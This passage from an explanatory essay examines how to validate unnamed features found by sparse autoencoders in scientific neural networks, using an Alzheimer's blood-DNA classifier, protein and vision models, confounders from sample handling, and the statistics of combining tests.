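AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of patients a test correctly flags against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging someone changes. The area under it is the chance that a random patient scores higher than a random healthy person (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect test). The neutrino researchers gave their latents the same kind of score.

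If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 ways to pair a patient with a control, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the patient scored higher in about 122 of them. If one patient dropped from the highest score to the lowest, 13 pairs would change and the AUROC would fall by 0.08. Because one person can change the result this much, the interval is wide, ranging from a nearly useless classifier at 0.56 to an excellent one at 0.95.

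The published intervals are also too wide to establish that fragment length generalizes better than methylation. If the methods were equally good and the errors in their results were independent, a gap of at least 0.23 would arise by chance about 16% of the time. A paired comparison could give a different answer, because the same 25 people took both tests.

The Parkinson's result is more precise, and Goodfire takes it as a sign that the classifier responds to Alzheimer's specifically rather than to brain degeneration in general. However, a classifier that had learned how one study handled its patients' blood would also fail on Parkinson's data if the Parkinson's study had handled everyone's blood the same way.

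### Earlier and larger studies

There was already some evidence of a link with Alzheimer's. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* describes an earlier exploratory study in which Alzheimer's patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people, but less of it in fragments of around 166 and 500 base pairs. This is consistent with the idea that fragment lengths change in Alzheimer's. Goodfire's narrower claim, that nobody had systematically applied such measurements to the disease, may still be right.

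The data-archive entry *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* reports that fragment patterns also detected Alzheimer's in a larger group of 645 people, but it gives no accuracy. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Annapragada, Foda and colleagues, 2026) reports altered patterns in several conditions, including neurodegenerative ones, among 1,576 people. The two sources give almost identical numbers for some patient groups, so they probably describe much of the same data and shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Two of the researchers called their neurodegenerative results preliminary in an interview for The Pathologist, *Diagnostics Explores the Fragmentome* (2026).

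Neither source tests the eleven measurements. Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

### How blood handling could produce the same result

Suppose patients give blood at a memory clinic, where the tubes wait several hours, while healthy volunteers give blood at a laboratory that processes it at once. If waiting changes fragment lengths, a classifier could use that real difference to separate the two groups even if Alzheimer's had no effect on DNA, and the nine latents would still follow fragment length. There is no evidence that this happened at Oxford, but several experiments show that it could.

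In *Pre-analytical storage effects on ALU- and LINE1-derived cell-free DNA biomarkers*, Zhao, Ying and colleagues (2026) split blood samples from healthy older people and stored the portions under different conditions. They measured the ratio of long to short fragments in two families of repeated DNA sequences. After six hours at room temperature, the ratio rose in both families, probably because white blood cells burst and released long DNA. After six hours in a refrigerator, it rose in one family and fell in the other.

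Other results are less consistent. Dohmen, De Santis and colleagues (2026), in *Pre‐analytical optimization of cell‐free DNA and extracellular vesicle‐derived DNA*, found no significant change in fragment length in blood left standing for up to 96 hours, but freezing the plasma for two weeks shortened the fragments. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* reports that fragment size varied among seven DNA extraction kits. The review of fragment research describes a study in which short fragments became more common half an hour after a meal and less common after two hours.

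Ranking the regions within each person removes some of these effects. If waiting lengthened every fragment by the same amount, the ranks of the average lengths would not change. But ranks can change even when the same amount of stray DNA enters every region. Suppose burst cells add 100 long fragments to each of two regions:

| | Short fragments before | Short fragments after |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
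| Region B | 100 of 400 (25%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Region A had the larger share of short fragments before the processing delay, but region B had it afterwards. This is a practical concern because, according to *The effect of pre-analytical and physiological variables on cell-free DNA fragmentation*, different collection tubes and processing times left overall fragment sizes unchanged but could alter the pattern across the genome, which the eleven measurements depend on.

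### Why another cohort may not settle it

Goodfire acknowledges that its analysis can show what drives the model's predictions, but not whether this reflects biology or the way the data were collected. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and explanations would not answer that question. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model. Neither property concerns how the disease works, so a reliable model with a faithful explanation can still rely on something unrelated to the disease.

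Testing on new populations does catch some of these models. Oh and Jin describe networks that diagnosed a viral lung infection from chest X-rays, partly from the markers that label left and right. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, which used different markers. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer differed between positive and negative images, the networks lost about half their performance.

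Suppose that patients' blood waits longer than controls' blood in every cohort anyone can test, and that one classifier measures an effect of Alzheimer's while another measures an effect of waiting. If both effects match the diagnosis equally well, a validation test gives both classifiers the same score, because it only compares predictions with diagnoses. Adding a cohort helps only if patients' blood doesn't wait longer there. Outside validation therefore removes only the confounders that vary between populations.

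The argument is sound, but a confounder that follows diagnosis perfectly everywhere must be rare. Some patients' tubes will reach the laboratory quickly, and some controls' tubes will arrive late. If a study records the times, researchers can compare people whose blood waited equally long. Success in many cohorts with different procedures would also make any one handling error a less likely explanation. A single test on 25 people is much weaker evidence against such an error, and it might not even reveal a confounder that was present at Oxford but weaker in OPTIMA.

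### Samples that would break the tie

Oh and Jin consider a case decisive when the two explanations predict different answers. Their example is a sick patient who lies in the X-ray machine the way healthy patients usually do. If such patients never turn up naturally, researchers have to alter the image or find a ward that positions everyone identically.

For blood, researchers could take several tubes from each person and handle some the way patients' samples were handled and the rest the way controls' samples were:

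| Sample | Score if the classifier follows handling | Score if it follows the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's blood, handled like a control's | Low | High |
| Control's blood, handled like a patient's | High | Low |

The experiment would need many people because this classifier makes too many mistakes for one tube of blood to be conclusive, whereas one clear X-ray might be enough to show that a network relies on positioning. The classifier's scores could also reflect both handling and disease. In that case, each person's score would change with handling, but patients would still score higher than controls whose blood had been treated the same way.

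A large British study called SANDBOX could provide blood samples that were all collected by the same procedure. According to MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025), it is enrolling 1,000 patients referred by their family doctors and using collection kits that preserve blood at room temperature. The entry rules in NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* exclude anyone who already has a dementia diagnosis, so a diagnosis can't affect how staff handle the blood, and drugs prescribed after diagnosis can't explain the result. Prima Mente sponsors the study, and GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports that the study uses Pleiades.

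If researchers fixed the eleven measurements and their weights beforehand, SANDBOX could also provide a much more precise estimate. With 300 Alzheimer's patients among the 1,000 people, an AUROC of 0.78 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.81. The researchers would still need to compare people within each site, because a clinic with more severe cases might also send its samples farther. They should also analyze home and clinic samples separately, since people with worse symptoms may be less likely to take part from home.

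A good result would rule out most handling errors, but patients could still differ from the other participants in diet, medication or other illnesses. Geneticists could test a suspected cause of mutations by exposing cells to it, but researchers can't give people Alzheimer's to see how their blood changes. The nearest substitute is to take blood from the same people for years under one protocol. If the eleven measurements change as the disease develops, and stay steady in people without it who are the same age and have similar health and medication, the disease would be a much more likely cause.

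## Which criteria carry over to unnamed features

A larger group of patients could show whether Goodfire's eleven blood measurements were a chance result. It might not show whether they reflect Alzheimer's disease or the way clinics store blood. Other tests have similar gaps. Researchers in the earlier cases relied on seven main criteria, and each one excludes some artefacts but misses others:

| Criterion | Excludes | Lets through | Claim it supports |
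|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a null model | Whatever the null model can reproduce, such as chance correlations | Artefacts the null model lacks, such as smoothness or answering habits | None alone, but the other claims need it |
| Recurrence | Quirks of one seed or sample | Artefacts of the method or of data collection | Reproducible |
| Out-of-sample prediction | Lucky results from a long search | Confounders that persist in the new data | Reproducible, and weakly that it tracks a cause |
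| Independent methods | Artefacts of one method | Faults in data that both methods use | Reproducible, and that it tracks a cause if the measurements are also independent |
| Intervention on the network | Features that the output ignores | Confounders that the network has learned to use | Used by the model |
| Teaching | Sets of examples with nothing useful in common | Practice effects, and patterns other than the network's own | Tracks a cause |
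| Producing the cause | Confounders that the experiment holds fixed | Other causes with the same effect | Tracks a cause |

None of these requires a name for the feature, although producing the cause does require some idea of what to change.

### Null models and empty descriptions

A null model can only rule out artefacts that it reproduces. Random numbers were a good null model for stock returns, where the components that explained more variance than random numbers would turned out to match industries. The same test works poorly for interest rates, because level, slope and curvature can pass it just from rates varying smoothly with maturity.

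Better null models are easy to build for networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising all of a network's weights, randomising only one block of layers, or using a copy saved partway through training. A feature that still appears when one block is randomised does not depend on what that block learned. Twenty randomised copies are enough for a basic test. If training had no effect on a feature's score, the chance of the feature scoring higher in the trained network than in all 20 copies would be 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

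*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) shows why unnamed features need this comparison. It examines Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. Between 41% and 55% of the learned features matched no entry in the standard catalogues of gene functions. Of these unmatched features, 95% to 98.5% fell into groups with matched features that were active at the same time, which the paper takes as evidence that most of them are not random noise. But there were only 6 to 12 groups, and they covered 96% to 99.5% of all features, so almost any feature would have landed in one. The result is weak evidence without a count of how often meaningless features do too. The paper acknowledges this problem, and that nobody tested the features by altering genes.

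Sometimes the test itself is at fault, because a candidate with no content can get a perfect score. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. Physicists often try to replace a complicated system with a few variables. One standard test of the result is closure, which requires that the variables' future values be predictable from those variables alone. The researchers tried a description that assigns zero to every state, which passes perfectly because its future value is always zero.

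This empty description passed the closure test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. It failed on the other five only because their equations are undefined at zero, for example because of a division by zero. More data would not have made the test reject it on the 124, because its prediction is correct for any amount of data.

The researchers then added a second test, which required the description to preserve measurable quantities chosen beforehand. The empty description failed it on all 129 systems. The researchers also built 24 systems whose correct descriptions they knew. Closure alone accepted 47 of 72 empty or irrelevant descriptions of these systems, while the two tests together rejected all 72 and accepted all 24 correct ones. But on the 129 published systems, the two tests together also rejected every serious candidate that the researchers' method proposed. The two tests are therefore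 good at rejecting empty descriptions, but they have not yet identified a good one for a realistic chaotic system.

Sparse autoencoders have a milder version of this problem. Korznikov and colleagues found, using artificial data, that a dictionary can reconstruct the activations fairly well while missing nearly all the true features.

### Recurrence, new data and other methods

Testing whether a network's features recur takes little compute. Each dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a language model took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. But training another dictionary on the same activity tests only the dictionary, not the network or the data. Even new data can contain the same fault as the old data. The mutational signature SBS48 recurred at several sequencing centres, but it is probably an artefact.

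The result also depends on what counts as the same feature. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, all four dictionaries had a latent that responded to bright, clean events, but it passed all the validation tests in only three. A latent for noisy events passed in only one, although the other three dictionaries had latents with a similar response.

Failure to recur is weaker evidence against a feature than it might seem, because of the ambiguity psychologists call rotation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in GPT-2, which changed from seed to seed, still occupied much the same space. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one dictionary, and it did almost as well on another. When an unnamed latent fails to recur, it is therefore worth checking whether the space spanned by a group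 of latents does.

Out-of-sample prediction was especially useful in finance, where later returns showed that luck explained only a small part of most published factors. It is poor at exposing a confounder that is also present in the new data, as the way blood samples are handled could be.

Agreement between methods is useful evidence when the methods would fail in different ways. PCA's tenth component in the neutrino network was also a mixture of brightness and cleanness, so the sparse autoencoder probably did not create that pattern. But both methods used the same activity from the same simulated events, so a fault in the simulation would affect both. The Big Five have better support of this kind, because people's ratings of themselves agree with their spouses' ratings of them.

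### How often ablation supports a feature's label

Null Controls also tests how far a correlation predicts what a feature does. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers each of two small language models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. They labelled each latent with the next token most enriched when the latent was active. An enrichment of 4 means the token is four times as common when the latent is active as in the text overall.

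The researchers required an enrichment above 4 and tried this test on 16 null features, including random directions and latents that were almost never active. None scored above 1.2. This is a good result, but the nulls were easy to reject, and the researchers say the set was limited.

They then took the 150 most enriched latents from each layer and ablated them on text they had not used for labelling. A latent passed if ablating it made the model worse at predicting that latent's token, by clearly more than it did for other tokens. For comparison, they also ablated latents from the same layer that were about equally active but had different labels.

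Ablation supported 45% of the 405 testable latents, compared with 0.5% of the controls. This gap shows that enrichment gives information about what a latent does, but more than half of the latents that passed the enrichment test failed the ablation test.

Another 191 latents had labels too rare in the new text to test, and counting them as failures would lower the 45% to 31%. Of these, 118 shared the label "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. Their enrichment was about as high as the other latents', so high enrichment did not show that a label would be useful beyond the text that suggested it.

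Some latents may have failed because the ablation test missed real effects. To measure the test's power, the researchers removed directions calculated to affect the prediction of a particular token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these effects. There, 40% of the enriched latents passed the test, so if it misses one real effect in ten, the true share is about 0.40/0.90, or 44%. The share could be higher, because ordinary latents probably have weaker effects than directions chosen for their effect. In the larger model, removing the calculated directions often had the opposite of the intended effect, so the check could not measure the test's power.

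The researchers also tried adding each latent where it was normally inactive. 65% of the latents passed this test, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. The researchers did not run matched controls for the addition test, so it is unclear how many unrelated latents would also have passed. Adding a feature also tests something different from removing it, because redundant pathways can hide the effect of a removal. Dead Salmons recommends more varied interventions for this reason, such as replacing part of the activity with activity from another input.

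An unnamed feature has no label to test, but researchers could run a similar experiment. They could remove the feature on one set of inputs and record which outputs change, then check whether removing it on a new set changes the same outputs, and changes them more than removing equally active controls does.

### Matching features between two protein models

To check whether an unnamed feature recurs in a different network, researchers need to translate one network's activity into the other's. Null Controls tests such translations on ESM-2, a family of networks trained to predict hidden amino acids in proteins.

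For each of three pairs of ESM-2 models of different sizes, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's. They accepted a map if it explained more than half of the variance in the second model's activity, or if the two models scored above 0.5 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how similar two sets of activity are. They then made five false maps for each pair, for example by rotating the real map at random or shuffling which proteins went together.

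The test accepted 12 of the 15 false maps, all 12 because of CKA. CKA compares the two models' activity as a whole and doesn't use the map, so rotating the map doesn't change the score. A test using only explained variance would have rejected all 15 false maps, but also the real map in at least two of the three pairs.

An intervention separated the real maps from the false ones much better. The researchers changed the first model's activity at one position in a protein, used the map to translate that change, and applied the result to the second model. If the map is right, both models' predictions should shift in the same way. The typical correlation between the shifts was close to 1.00 for the real maps and 0.03 or less for the false ones. When the researchers also required a high correlation, they rejected all 15 false maps and kept the three real ones.

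This is encouraging for unnamed features because the intervention doesn't require anyone to know what the activity represents, though both models must predict the same kind of output. The intervention tests the map as a whole, so a particular feature could be missing from the second model even if the map is good overall.

### Teaching and changing the cause

Teaching requires a pupil whose performance someone can score. Four grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's moves, but the study had no control group. There is no comparable human expert on raw neutrino signals, but a second network could be the pupil, as earlier versions of AlphaZero were. A network is a less convincing pupil because it can learn an artefact as well as a concept. If the examples are microscope images with interference fringes, the network may learn to recognise the fringes.

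The best evidence that a feature tracks something in the world comes from introducing its suspected cause and seeing the feature appear. For example, cells exposed to aristolochic acid developed almost exactly the mutational signature found in tumours, although another chemical produced a similar one.

The nearest equivalent for a network is to change its input, as physicists did when they added noisy pulses to simulated neutrino events. This tests what a latent responds to, while ablation tests whether the network uses that latent, so neither can replace the other.

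### What is different about networks

Network researchers can run experiments that factor analysts cannot run on people. They can retrain a network from a different random seed, build an untrained copy, and change any part of the network's activity while holding the rest fixed.

Sparse autoencoder latents also avoid one form of factor indeterminacy. Six test scores left a third of the variance in a pupil's g undetermined, even when the loadings were known exactly. A sparse autoencoder calculates each latent directly from the network's activity, which researchers can record in full, so two people with the same dictionary will get the same value for every latent on every input.

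Exact values do not help in choosing a dictionary, because another seed or size can give different latents whose values are just as exact. The choice of layer matters too, since a feature missing from one dictionary may still be elsewhere in the network. In the neutrino network, no latent for depth in the detector passed the tests in the last layer, but one in a second-layer dictionary separated events by depth almost perfectly, with a score of 0.986.

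Measuring a network's activity exactly also leaves open what that activity reflects in the world. Pleiades' activity on a blood sample will include any effect of how the sample was handled, and retraining the network on the same samples would not remove that effect.

Easy access also makes chance findings more likely. The neutrino network has eight blocks of layers, and the main dictionary had 1,024 latents. A researcher who trained a dictionary of that size for each block and compared every latent with ten properties would make 81,920 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 4,100 would look significant even if no latent followed any of the properties. Finance researchers had the same problem with only hundreds of proposed factors.

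### Known concepts as a test for unknown ones

Beattie and colleagues followed their known-answer test on everyday scenes with two more in biology.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of the vision model DINOv3 for about 56,000 photographs of fish, without any information about anatomy. They then looked for latents that matched ten body parts, such as the head, the eye and the dorsal fin, which people had marked in other photographs. They found latents for seven of the ten, using the same standard as before, an average precision of at least 0.3. Parts that took up more of the images were easier to find.

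The second test was closer to real research. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are butterfly species whose local forms have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists have spent decades working out how to tell them apart. Beattie and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on about 25,000 butterfly images and ranked the latents by how well they separated the two species in three pairs of lookalikes:

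selectivity = 2 × |A − 0.5|

Here A is the probability that a random image of one species activates the latent more than a random image of the other. If A is 0.9, the selectivity is 0.8. A latent that can't separate the species has a selectivity of 0.

A butterfly expert on the team then examined the five highest-ranked latents for each pair. The top latent always matched a known difference, such as the position of a red patch on the forewing, and between three and five of the five matched in total. One latent also picked out an *erato* image that had been mislabelled *melpomene*, which suggests that the latent was responding to the wing pattern.

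This is a good result for the method, especially because the ranking used only species labels. But in some pairs, one or two of the top five latents matched no known trait. They could reflect differences that biologists have missed or differences in how people photographed the specimens. A known-answer test can't distinguish between these explanations, and someone looking for a discovery would care most about these latents.

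Success on known concepts is probably some guide to success on unknown ones, but there is reason to expect worse results on the unknown ones. Common and conspicuous things are easier for a sparse autoencoder to learn and more likely to have names already, so the concepts people have missed may be more like the rare fish parts.

The test also measures how many known concepts the method finds, without measuring how many of its latents are real. The fish dictionary had 16,384 latents. Finding one good latent for each of seven body parts leaves 16,377 unexplained, and the result would be the same whether most of those were meaningful or noise.

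Success with one network also doesn't guarantee success with another. On the everyday scenes, the best version of the method found 58% of the labelled categories in DINOv3 but only 9% in Perception Encoder, another large vision model. Anyone studying a new scientific network would need to test the method on that network too.

Artificial data allow a more direct check, because all the features are known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features. For features common enough for the dictionaries to learn, a classifier using 16 latents detected a feature's presence with over 99% accuracy in almost every dictionary, but the average cosine similarity between latents and their matching true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Dictionaries with nearly perfect scores on known concepts can therefore differ greatly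 in quality.

A classifier limited to one latent was more informative. Its accuracy on common features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the dictionary matched the true features. For rare features, the correlation was 0.01, so better-matching dictionaries were no better at detecting them. Chanin included the rare features as a control, but they are also a reasonable stand-in for concepts nobody has noticed.

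Chanin's data also revealed a fault in one of the standard tests for language models, which checks whether removing certain latents corrects a classifier that relies on a misleading shortcut. A perfect dictionary, made from the true features, scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. Nobody could have noticed this in a real language model, where the true features are unknown.

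If the method includes a language model, the model may also be remembering the answers. Null Controls tested a language model on five pairs of competing scientific ideas, three from history and two invented, asking which idea in each pair reinterpreted an existing theory. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with the names disguised, when guessing would score 50%. A system that describes features could similarly do well on famous concepts and fail on new ones.

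A better known-answer test would use rare and subtle concepts, preferably ones that scientists discovered after the network's training data were collected. In cancer genetics, the colibactin signature comes close to such a test, because researchers extracted it before anyone knew its cause.

### How much a second test adds

Suppose researchers have 1,000 candidate features, of which 100 are real. Their test has 80% power, so it accepts 80 of the real ones. It also accepts 5% of the 900 false ones, which is 45. Of the 125 features that pass, 64% are real.

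Researchers then give the 125 features that passed the first test a second one with the same power and false-positive rate. If the two tests' errors are independent, 64 of the 80 real features and about 2 of the 45 false ones pass again, so 97% of the features that pass both tests are real. But the two tests together reject 36 of the original 100 real features.

The calculation is quicker with odds. Each pass multiplies the odds that a feature is real by 0.80/0.05 = 16. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 16 to 9 after one pass, and reach 256 to 9 after two. If only 1% of the candidates were real, 14% of those that passed one test would be real, and 72% of those that passed two. Researchers who search very large dictionaries may therefore need more than two tests.

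All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose some of the 45 false features passed the first test because of a flaw that the second test shares, so that they are certain to pass again:

| Share of the 45 due to a shared flaw | False features that pass both tests | Share of passing features that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 97% |
| 10% | 7 | 91% |
| 50% | 24 | 73% |
| 100% | 45 | 59% |

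In the last row, the share of passing features that are real falls slightly below the 64% after one test, because the second test rejects some real features and no false ones. If the second test repeated the first, the same 125 features would pass and the share would stay at 64%. In both cases, passing the second test adds no evidence that a feature is real.

Two tests can easily share a flaw without the researcher noticing. Giving the same questionnaire in a second country does little to rule out a habit of agreeing with statements if people there have the same habit. In networks, recurrence across seeds and ablation both favour directions that account for much of the activity, even though they look like very different tests. Neither checks how the data were collected, so a latent that tracks how long blood sat in a tube could pass both. A much better second test for that latent would be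 to split each person's blood and store the portions for different lengths of time, though this would be a poor way to catch a feature that appeared by chance.
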